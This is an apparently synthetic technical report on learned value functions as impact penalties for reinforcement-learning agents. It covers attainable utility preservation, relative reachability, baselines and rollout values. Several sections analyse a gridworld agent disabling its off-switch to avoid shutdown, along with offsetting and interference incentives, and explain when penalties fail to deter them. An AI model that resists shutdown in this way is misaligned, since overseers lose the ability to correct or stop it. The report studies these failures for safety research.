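# Learned value functions as estimates of an AI agent's long-term impact

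## What is a learned value function, and how does it measure impact?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A value function, one of the field's basic tools, assigns each situation a number equal to the reward the agent can expect from then on, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. Game-playing programs use value functions to compare moves without playing every possible game to the end.

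From about 2018, a few AI safety researchers also used value functions to measure how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, with the aim of solving the side-effects problem. A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but that reward doesn't penalize breaking a vase on the shortest path, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore subtract a general-purpose impact penalty from the task reward. The penalty grows with how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Breaking the vase prevents every later task that involves it, so the action incurs a penalty even though the designer never mentioned vases.

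An agent can use a value function to estimate what it could still achieve, which takes less computation than simulating the future. The agent learns the function once, from experience, and then evaluates it whenever it needs an estimate.

### Values, discounting and rollouts

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$, perhaps partly by chance. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value function of a policy as

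$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. An asterisk marks the best possible policy: $V^*(s)$ is the most the agent can expect from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect after starting with $a$.

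Murphy's textbook has a small example that will do for most of what follows. Picture a corridor of three squares, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ from top to bottom, with an exit at each end. Either exit finishes the episode. Leaving by the bottom exit pays 1 and everything else pays 0, so the best policy is to walk down. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal Q-values are these:

| Square | Step up | Step down |
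|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | 0.81 |
| $s_2$ | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| $s_3$ | 0.81 | 1 |

From $s_3$ the reward is one step away and counts in full. From $s_2$ it comes a step later and shrinks to 0.9, and from $s_1$ it shrinks to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The "step up" column shows what happens when the agent leaves this path. Stepping up from $s_2$ is a detour that the agent can undo, so the value falls only from 0.9 to 0.73. Stepping up from $s_1$ takes the agent out of the wrong exit for good, so the value drops to zero. The values therefore differ between a delay and an irreversible loss, although nobody designed them to.

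A rollout, which simulates the future step by step under a given policy, gives the same numbers. If the agent starts in $s_1$ and walks down, its discounted rewards add up to $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1$. If the environment involves chance, one averages the totals from many rollouts. Unless the agent acts in the real environment, rollouts require a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

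The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count toward the value. Murphy interprets it as a survival probability, with a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at each step. An agent with $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ is therefore expected to last about $T$ steps. This number of steps, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is called the effective horizon. Its length in real time depends on both $\gamma$ and the length of a step. Murphy notes that with steps of a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to two seconds. In *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026), where a step is a trading day, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of 100 trading days.

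A reward at the effective horizon keeps roughly 37% of its weight, but the weight falls steeply beyond that. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with daily steps, a reward a year away keeps under 3% of its weight. A reward ten years away keeps about one part in $10^{16}$, which is too small for any learned estimate to distinguish from its own noise. An effective horizon of ten years in daily steps needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.9997.

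### Learning a value by bootstrapping

The Monte Carlo method is one of two basic ways to learn a value function from experience. The agent follows its policy to the end of a run, records the total discounted reward, and moves its estimate for the starting state towards that total. This is like a rollout, except that the result of each run is kept in the learned estimate. Murphy notes that the totals vary a great deal from run to run, since each is a sum of many chance outcomes, and that the agent learns nothing until the run is over.

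Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After a single step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, consists of one real reward and one estimate, namely the agent's current guess about the next state. Training one estimate towards another in this way is bootstrapping. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the practical difference plainly: the Monte Carlo target requires a whole episode, while the temporal-difference target is available at every time step. Q-learning, the variant that most impact penalties use, applies the same idea to $Q^*$. Its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action.

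Murphy traces Q-learning through the corridor, starting from a table of zeros and with $\eta = 1$. In the first episode the agent wanders until it leaves by the bottom exit, and the only entry that changes is the value of stepping down from $s_3$, which becomes 1. In the second episode the agent steps from $s_2$ to $s_3$, whose value is already 1, and records $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third it steps from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and records 0.81. The values along the best path are now correct. Each update used information from only one step ahead, so the reward's effect spread backwards through the table by one square per episode.

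A learned value is useful because it can summarise a future that the agent never simulated, as the 0.81 at $s_1$ does for three steps. It also calls for caution, because each estimate depends on later ones. The 0.81 is right because the 0.9 below it was right, and the 0.9 was right because the 1 was. Q-learning with a table provably converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Neural networks, which replace the table when there are too many states to list, lack that guarantee, and Murphy gives a seven-state example in which the estimates grow without bound. Q-learning can also learn from any record of past steps, including another system's logs. The quality of the result then depends on coverage, meaning whether the record includes the states and actions that someone later asks about.

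Rollouts and bootstrapping are less opposed than they sound. An agent can simulate $n$ steps, add up the rewards, and put a learned value in place of everything after that:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 1$ this is the temporal-difference target, and with $n$ as long as the episode it is a plain rollout.

### Option value and reachability

A value function for the task reward forecasts how well the task will go. Measuring impact requires value functions for other rewards, which the agent is not trying to collect. These auxiliary value functions are used only for measurement. Optimal value functions suit this purpose because they take a maximum over policies, so $V^*_i(s)$ is what the agent could get under reward $i$ if it tried, whether or not it ever does. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*,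 call this "attainable utility" for that reason.

The general notion is option value, which is what remains achievable from a state, whether or not anyone achieves it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses "optionality" for being in a state that leaves more future goals attainable. It ties this informal notion to POWER, a formal measure by Turner and coauthors, rather than to the set of states the agent can reach. POWER averages attainable value over a distribution of goals. The options are normally the agent's own, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes of two of the methods below.

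The simplest option is being able to get somewhere. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as the optimal value of a reward of 1 for arriving at $y$ and 0 otherwise:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the agent is already at $y$, the number of steps is zero and $R(y;y) = 1$. From anywhere else, reachability is $\gamma$ times the average reachability from the next state, under the best action. So a state one step away from $y$ has reachability $\gamma \times 1$, a state two steps away has $\gamma \times \gamma$, and if the target is certain and $n$ steps off,

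$$R(x;y) = \gamma^n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and three steps to go, that is 0.729. (The corridor table has 0.81 at the same distance because Murphy's convention pays the reward during the last step, and Krakovna's discounts that step as well.)

Reachability is an average over chance outcomes. If the best route reaches the target in three steps half of the time and otherwise never reaches it, reachability is half of 0.729, or about 0.36. A target that the agent is certain to reach, but only after ten steps, scores 0.35. Reachability thus combines how likely the agent is to reach the target with how soon, and the number alone doesn't show whether a target is uncertain or far away. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the effect of time and leaves the probability of ever reaching the target.

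### Three formulas for impact

The methods that recur throughout this report all compare option values in the situation the agent's action produces with those in a baseline, which describes how things would otherwise have been.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, starts from a set of auxiliary rewards, which may be random. For each auxiliary reward $i$ the agent learns a Q-function $Q_i$. The penalty for action $a$ compares it with the no-op $\varnothing$, the action of doing nothing:

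$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Since multiplying a reward by ten changes nothing about the behaviour it encourages but makes every difference ten times larger, the method divides by a scale term, $\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

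with $\lambda$ setting how much caution the designer wants. (The 2020 version drops the scale term and divides by the number of auxiliary rewards.)

In the corridor, suppose the agent has a no-op and the reward at the bottom exit is the only auxiliary reward. Waiting one step in $s_1$ has a value of $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. Stepping down has a value of 0.81, a difference of 0.081, or 11% of the scale term. Stepping up, out of the wrong exit, has a value of 0, so the difference equals the scale term and the penalty is the full $\lambda$. Any action that ends all further reward incurs this same penalty, so with $\lambda$ above 1, the agent will not finish an episode to collect a task reward of 1.

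Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalises actions that increase what the agent can do as well as those that decrease it. Turner and colleagues defend this by pointing out that an agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the off-switch raises nearly every auxiliary value. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues agree, but note that the agent is also penalised for making useful improvements.

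Relative reachability, their own measure, counts only losses. It takes every state $x$ in the set of all states $\mathcal{S}$, compares its reachability from the agent's current state $s_t$ with its reachability from the baseline state $s'_t$, and averages the drops:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'_t;x) - R(s_t;x),\; 0\right).$$

Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so breaking one vase carried the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Averaging over all states fixes this, though perhaps only partly. In a world that consists of several vases, each intact or broken, with $\gamma = 1$, breaking one vase makes half of all arrangements unreachable and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second brings the total to 0.75, a third brings it to 0.875, and the tenth adds only about a thousandth. The same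 pattern occurs whenever a world has many independent parts. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about them, which would change these penalties.

The two measures are closely related. If AUP has one auxiliary reward per state, which gives 1 for reaching that state, its auxiliary values are approximately the states' reachabilities. The remaining difference is whether to count only losses or all changes.

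The third method pays the agent for the options it keeps. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent imagines that a second, unknown task will follow the present one in the same environment, with no reset in between. A future task $i$ consists of reaching some goal state, and $F(i)$ is its probability, equal for all states in their experiments. The future-task reward is

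$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V^*_i(s), \qquad V^*_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right],$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to goal $i$ and $\beta$ is the weight of future tasks against the current one. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, in line with the reading of $\gamma$ as a survival probability: at each step there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the next task begins now. The value inside the sum is reachability again.

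In this plain form, the reward can give the agent an incentive to interfere. If a human is about to eat some food, which would make future tasks involving that food impossible, the agent gains by taking the food away. The full version therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, and gives the reward only when both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, the value becomes $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$, where $n$ is the agent's distance from the goal and $n'$ is the reference agent's. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent is four steps away and the reference agent is two steps away, the value is 0.656 instead of the 0.81 that the default policy would have given. The difference of 0.154 is exactly the relative-reachability penalty for that goal. An agent only one step away would still get 0.81, so there is no bonus for having more options than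 the default provides.

### Compared with what?

This leaves open which baseline to use, and the choice matters more than it may seem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that in this literature the baseline is a reference point for measuring change and need not be a good outcome.

The starting-state baseline compares the current state with the state when the agent began. It counts every change since then as the agent's impact, even changes other people cause. If a diner is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, the agent therefore has a reason to take the dish first.

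The inaction baseline compares the present with how things would stand had the agent never acted. It therefore doesn't count the diner's actions as the agent's impact, but it creates an incentive that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt can collect its reward and then put the vase back to reduce its measured impact, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

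The stepwise baseline, used in the AUP formula above, compares each action with doing nothing at that same step. The rescue counts once, when it happens, which leaves nothing to offset later. The known weakness of this baseline is delayed effects, so the future-task method returns to an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, a no-op at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

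### Why not simply compute it?

Relative reachability can be computed exactly in a toy world. It requires a number for every pair of states, and the early test worlds had a few dozen states, so a table of a few thousand entries was enough. But the table grows with the square of the number of states. SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2020, has billions of states, and a billion states make $10^{18}$ pairs. Computers run out of memory long before that. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, could not run their exact method on a block-pushing puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

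Simulation avoids the table but has its own difficulties. In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave the agent five actions and, by default, thirty auxiliary rewards. If each step were a day, looking a year ahead for every combination of action and reward would take about 55,000 simulated steps per decision, before any averaging over chance. The simulation also needs a good policy for each of the thirty rewards, found in advance, because the measure depends on the best the agent could do on each one. The world model must also stay accurate for the whole year. The agents in these early papers that used rollouts had perfect models of very small worlds.

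Averaging over chance can be the hardest part of estimating value. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyses a chain of forks in which one wrong turn forfeits the reward. If the policy errs with a fixed probability at each fork, the number of rollouts needed for a usable estimate grows exponentially with the number of forks ahead. A policy that chooses correctly half of the time gets through twenty forks about once in a million runs. The paper concludes that long horizons call for a learned value or another bootstrapped estimate. This argument depends on the policy erring that often, and a near-perfect policy would need far fewer runs.

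A learned value function moves the heavy computation to training. AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary reward, and computing an action's penalty then takes two lookups in each. For reachability, Krakovna and colleagues replace the table of pairs with a goal-conditioned value network, a single network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of pursuing that goal from that state. Its two small halves each produce a short list of numbers, one from the current state and the other from the goal. The product of the two lists, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, is the estimated reachability. After each step the agent takes, the training procedure makes a bootstrapped update for ten goals drawn from a store of a hundred states the agent has already visited. This avoids filling in the table, and the network can also estimate reachability for pairs it was not trained on.

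Training produces a single number for each combination of state, action and auxiliary reward. This number is built up from past experience through many one-step corrections, each of which uses the current estimate for the next step. Future rewards are discounted at a rate chosen in advance. It is unclear whether the resulting number captures what a long simulation would show.

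## When can a stored value replace a rollout, and when can it not?

Even an exact Q-value can differ from the result of a rollout, because the two describe different futures. The optimal value $Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)$ is what the agent could attain under auxiliary reward $i$ if it did nothing for one step and then pursued that reward optimally. A no-op rollout shows what will happen if the agent does nothing now and keeps doing nothing.

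The difference disappears when nothing the agent does later can change the outcome. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, no later action will save it, so an exact value for any reward that needs the vase falls before the vase reaches the ground. Krakovna and colleagues use this example in their 2020 paper on future tasks to show a delayed effect that the stepwise baseline misses. The baseline does miss it if one compares only the vase's present condition, but comparing exact option values would catch it.

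In an example from the relative-reachability paper, the agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, two steps from the end, and walks away. The stored value is wrong here. It estimates attainable value, which stays high because the agent could still take the vase off at the next step, but an agent busy with another task won't do so.

### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues describe a case where the gap is about as wide as it can get. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps. There is one auxiliary reward, $R_{\text{on}}$, which pays 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. The discount factor in their experiments is $\gamma = 0.996$, so an agent that disables the switch at step 1 and then runs forever collects

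$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250.$$

The agent collects nothing after a shutdown, so disabling the switch is worth the full 250. But the AUP penalty compares disabling the switch with $Q(s_1,\varnothing)$, which is the value of waiting one step and then disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues put that value at $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, so the penalty is only 1.

Even a penalty of 1 seems too high. Under the stated definition, the agent earns 1 while it waits because it is still running. It then disables the switch in time, at step 2, and keeps earning 1 per step forever. The total is again 250, so the difference is 0. The figure of 249 would fit a slightly different reward that gives 1 only while the switch is disabled, since the agent would then lose one step's reward by waiting. Turner repeats the formula unchanged in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking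 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A penalty of 0 makes the argument slightly stronger.

The number 1 does have a meaning, as an upper limit. Take any action $a$ that the agent could equally well perform one step later with the same result, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Waiting and then taking $a$ is one of the things the agent can do after a no-op, so $Q^*(s,\varnothing)$ is at least $\gamma\,Q^*(s,a)$. It follows that

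$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; 1.$$

The one-step comparison measures at most the value lost by delaying an action one step, however much the action adds to the agent's prospects. An agent about to seize control of something therefore gets almost no penalty for it if it could still do so at the next step.

Dividing by the scale term doesn't help. With $R_{\text{on}}$ as the only auxiliary reward and $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for disabling the switch is at most $0.67 \times 1/249$, or about 0.003. Reaching the goal afterwards ends all auxiliary reward, so the net reward for that step is $1 - 0.67 = 0.33$, which more than offsets the earlier penalty. Changing $\lambda$ makes little difference, because at practically any setting where finishing the task is worthwhile, disabling the switch first is too. If the penalty counted the whole difference of 250,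 it would be about $\lambda$ for disabling the switch and another $\lambda$ for finishing the task. The total would then be $1 - 2\lambda$, or $-0.34$ at the same setting, and the agent would do better to let the shutdown happen.

To penalize the whole difference, Turner and colleagues have the agent compare auxiliary values after simulating several steps. The agent simulates the action followed by several no-ops, then simulates the same number of steps with only no-ops, and compares the values in the two final states. The value is 250 in the state where the agent is still running and 0 in the state where it has shut down.

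### The same values, read nine steps later

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds, each built around one way of misbehaving:

- **Options:** the agent can push a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the shortest path and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction:** the agent can disable its off-switch, as above.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put it back.
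- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it although its task doesn't require that.

An episode lasts at most 20 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it causes the side effect, the experimenters subtract 2 from its score, but the agent doesn't see this penalty.

Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the 30 Q-functions by tabular Q-learning, with 4,000 episodes of random exploration and then 2,000 in which it mostly followed its current best policy. The version called model-free AUP uses only the one-step formula. The full version plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld and reads the auxiliary values at the end of nine-step rollouts. The other variants each change one design choice.

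| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with nine-step rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
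| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The AUP agents with rollouts use the same auxiliary Q-values that the model-free agent learned. The successful agent passes Correction because of where it looks those values up, and more accurate training would not have fixed the model-free agent's failure. The successful agent also plans its actions with a perfect model, but that isn't enough to pass, since the starting-state and losses-only variants plan with the same model and still fail Correction.

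Model-free AUP leaves the off-switch alone only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, but it then also stops finishing tasks. This matches the arithmetic for $R_{\text{on}}$, although the experiment used random rewards. The stored values were enough on the other four levels. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that the values of unrelated goals tend to rise and fall together.

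The rollout length made no difference to the results as long as it left time for the relevant events to happen, which in Correction means two steps. This is easy to ensure with a known delay and a perfect simulator, but it would be much harder with a learned world model, whose errors compound from step to step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that most methods with learned models keep their rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps for this reason.

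Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their own gridworlds. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both studies, finds that the results agree except on the off-switch level with a starting-state baseline, where Turner's agent disables the switch and Krakovna's doesn't. Turner and colleagues attribute their result to the same delay problem. At the start the agent could still disable the switch, so its attainable values are already as high as they will be afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues guess that their agent leaves the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. The gridworlds have so few states that details of the set-up could easily account for the difference.

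*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, combines it with estimated values, and penalises only changes for the worse. In the table, AUP fails Correction when it counts only losses, even with rollouts.

### Turning the rollout into a value function

Reading the values at a single later step leaves a blind spot. If the vase breaks at step 10, a nine-step rollout misses it. In the relative-reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore take an average over the whole idle future. Write $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ after one no-op, in a world without chance, and let $s_0 = s$ and $s_{k+1} = I(s_k)$. The rollout value for auxiliary reward $i$ is

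$$RV_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_i(s_k).$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of what the agent could still attain from each state it would pass through while doing nothing. The impact penalty compares $RV_i$ after the action with $RV_i$ after a no-op.

Suppose the vase on the conveyor belt has an attainable value of 1 while the agent can still pick it up and 0 once it breaks, two steps later. Comparing attainable values directly gives $1 - 1 = 0$. The rollout value is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$, or about 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the vase had stayed on the table, the rollout value would be 1, so the penalty is the difference, $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98. The same calculation works for the off-switch with $\gamma = 0.996$. The rollout value is 250 after the agent disables the switch and $0.004 \times 250 = 1$ after a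 no-op, because one step of full attainable value remains before the shutdown. Comparing the rollout values recovers 249 of the 250.

This looks like an infinite simulation, but one can shorten it. Separate the first term of the sum from the rest:

$$RV_i(s) = (1-\gamma)V_i(s) + \gamma\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_i(s_{k+1}).$$

Everything after the factor $\gamma$ in the second term is the rollout value of the next state on the path. Hence

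$$RV_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_i(s) + \gamma\, RV_i(I(s)).$$

The recursion printed in the paper is slightly different, $(1-\gamma)\left(V_i(s) + \gamma\,RV_i(I(s))\right)$, with the factor $1-\gamma$ applied to both terms. This can't follow from the definition, because in a world where nothing changes, the average of a constant value should be that value, but the printed form gives about 1% of it at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rescaling would not fix this. The weights are multiplied by $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ at each step, which shrinks them about a hundredfold, so a vase that breaks two steps later would contribute only about one part in ten thousand of the total, and the rollout value would practically ignore the delayed effects it is meant to capture.

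The corrected recursion has the same form as the equation for any value function: a reward now, plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The policy is to do nothing, and the "reward" in each state is $(1-\gamma)V_i(s)$, the attainable value itself. So the rollout value is the value function of the no-op policy, and an agent can learn it by bootstrapping. After a no-op that leads from $s$ to $s'$, the update is

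$$RV_i(s) \leftarrow RV_i(s) + \eta\left[(1-\gamma)V_i(s) + \gamma\, RV_i(s') - RV_i(s)\right].$$

A stored value can therefore replace a no-op rollout if it is the value of the right policy. AUP's one-step formula fails on the off-switch because it uses the best policy's value as if it were the value of doing nothing.

A stored value can replace a rollout because the rollout value depends on one path at a time. The agent can store a number for each state and subtract two of them when it needs a penalty. But averaging over time steps before subtracting lets gains and losses at different steps cancel. Suppose a tool is available by default for the next 69 steps and never again, and an action makes it unavailable for those 69 steps and available from then on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, both futures have a rollout value of about one half, so the penalty is nearly zero. Comparing the two rollouts step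 by step would give a large difference at every step.

### What the agent would have to learn from

In the relative-reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to obtain the outcomes of no-ops, rather than learning the rollout value from experience. They left a version without such a model to later work. Their implementation also assumed a deterministic environment, so they have no stepwise results for the off-switch level, which involves chance. This second restriction is easy to lift in principle by replacing $RV_i(I(s))$ in the recursion with its average over the possible next states.

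Learning from experience requires, to begin with, a decent estimate of $V_i$, since one learned value now serves as the reward for another. The errors in $V_i$ pass through without growing. If every attainable value along the idle path is off by at most 0.05, their weighted average is too. (Errors in fitting the rollout value itself are another matter, and can build up over the horizon.)

Replacing a rollout with a stored value also requires data on inaction. Bootstrapping can join single no-ops from different episodes into one long path, so the agent need not have stayed idle for long periods. But it must have tried a no-op in each of the states that a long idle period leads to, and an agent that spends its time working seldom sees those states. In the vase example, the data must include the vase reaching the end of the belt at least once. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues estimated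 the outcome of a no-op from the agent's own experience, and assumed that the state stays the same wherever the agent had not yet tried one. In their small worlds, this gave results similar to those with an exact model. But the assumption errs in a risky direction, because an agent that has never waited to see what follows an action will estimate that nothing does.

The agent must learn about doing nothing while mostly doing something else, so the learning is off-policy. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) uses value functions as answers to predictive questions, each with its own signal, policy and time scale. One such question is how a robot's rotational velocity would change if it only rotated clockwise from then on. A robot can learn many of these answers from one stream of experience without following any of the policies for long. What an agent could still achieve if it did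 nothing from now on is a question of the same type.

The estimates can diverge when a neural network replaces the table, as in Murphy's seven-state example. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes gradient temporal-difference methods, which converge if the policy that collects the data stays fixed or changes slowly. An agent's policy may change too quickly while it is still learning its task, so it might make sense to train the rollout values once its behaviour has settled.

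More recent work applies the same recursion to whole distributions. A geometric horizon model is a generative model that, given a state and an action, produces samples of future states, with nearer ones more likely than distant ones. According to *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), the distribution $M$ that it learns satisfies

$$M(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[M(\cdot \mid s',a')\right],$$

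where $P$ is the distribution of the next state and $a'$ is the action that a fixed policy takes there. If that policy is to do nothing, the average of $V_i$ over samples from $M(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is exactly the rollout value after action $a$. One such model would serve all thirty auxiliary rewards, and also any that a designer thought of later, whereas learning $RV_i$ directly takes a separate function for each. Nobody seems to have tried this for an impact penalty.

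The model is attractive because it predicts a distant state directly. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) contrasts this with step-by-step prediction, in which small errors accumulate, and reports much more accurate models at every horizon it tests. A simpler option is to train a model to predict a later state in a log from an earlier one. However, the logs would have to contain long stretches of inaction, and real logs are often short and come from a mixture of policies.

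Like reachability, all of these summaries lose information about when events happen. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (2026) describes this as the drawback of predicting discounted future states directly. A rollout would distinguish a possible loss now from a certain loss later, and an overseer might want to respond to them differently.

### One counterfactual or the average of many

When outcomes are random, a learned rollout value averages over everything that might happen. Krakovna and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that this average is the wrong comparison. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and should not break it itself when the person wouldn't. To do this, it would have to know which case it is in. They suggest comparing the agent's effects with what would have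 happened given the same random events, but concede that it's unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make a good argument for the other side in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Many real environments are chaotic. Any ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, so if the agent compares one specific future with another, all its actions appear to have an enormous impact. A strong penalty on impact then leads the agent to do nothing, while a weak one allows real damage. A more accurate simulator makes this worse because it predicts more of the irrelevant differences. They take up Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, but knew of no method that did so.

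A learned rollout value comes close to averaging over possible futures. If moving a chair changes which days it rains next year but not how often, the average attainable value stays the same and the agent receives no penalty. The average is also informative in the vase example, where the vase survives 90% of the time by default. Breaking it changes the value by 0.9, while stopping the person from coming near it changes the value by only 0.1. Over long horizons, where nobody can predict individual events, the average seems more useful than a single rollout, even an accurate one.

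### The open door

A perfect rollout shares some of these failures, so compression does not cause them. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to go to the shop, which requires opening the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close it on the way out.

If losing the vase counts as 1 and we ignore discounting, the penalty for opening the door is 1, because the no-op rollout from the next state ends with a broken vase and the rollout from staying in the house doesn't. The agent receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline is standing next to an open door, which also ends with a broken vase, so walking to the shop adds no penalty. If the penalty counts only losses, closing the door adds none either, and the agent has no incentive to do it. Under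 AUP, which penalises changes in both directions, closing the door adds another 1 because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, so the total penalty is 2, compared with 1 for leaving the door open.

An exact rollout value would reproduce these numbers, because it equals the rollout. But the agent is penalized for opening the door as though it would then do nothing, which it never does. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection with the example of an agent that considers jumping. In the simulation the agent can only do nothing after it jumps, so it cannot plan its landing and the jump looks like a disaster. They propose that rollouts follow some other policy, such as the agent's current one.

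Predicting outcomes under the agent's current policy instead of inaction would help in the door example, because an agent that habitually closes doors would receive no penalty for opening one. But if the agent still uses a no-op baseline and chooses its actions one at a time, it gains nothing by closing the door once it is outside, since any penalty for opening it has already been applied. A stored value is also harder to learn for the current policy than for inaction, because the policy changes as the agent learns. Those changes alter the penalty, which in turn influences the policy.

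### Comparing with never having acted

Krakovna and colleagues use a different solution, the inaction baseline of their future-task method. In that baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact. If the agent leaves the door open, the vase breaks, which counts against it. Closing the door keeps the vase intact, so the agent has a reason to close it.

An inaction baseline can lead to offsetting, which the stepwise baseline was meant to prevent. In the conveyor-belt test of the relative-reachability paper, the agent with the inaction baseline and discounted reachability put the rescued vase back on the belt to break and received the lowest possible score. Agents with the stepwise baseline avoided this under every penalty. So did the agent with an inaction baseline and undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible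 and leaves no penalty to offset. However, on the off-switch level, the agent with that same baseline and measure disabled the switch. No variant of relative reachability or attainable utility with the inaction baseline reliably passed both tests.

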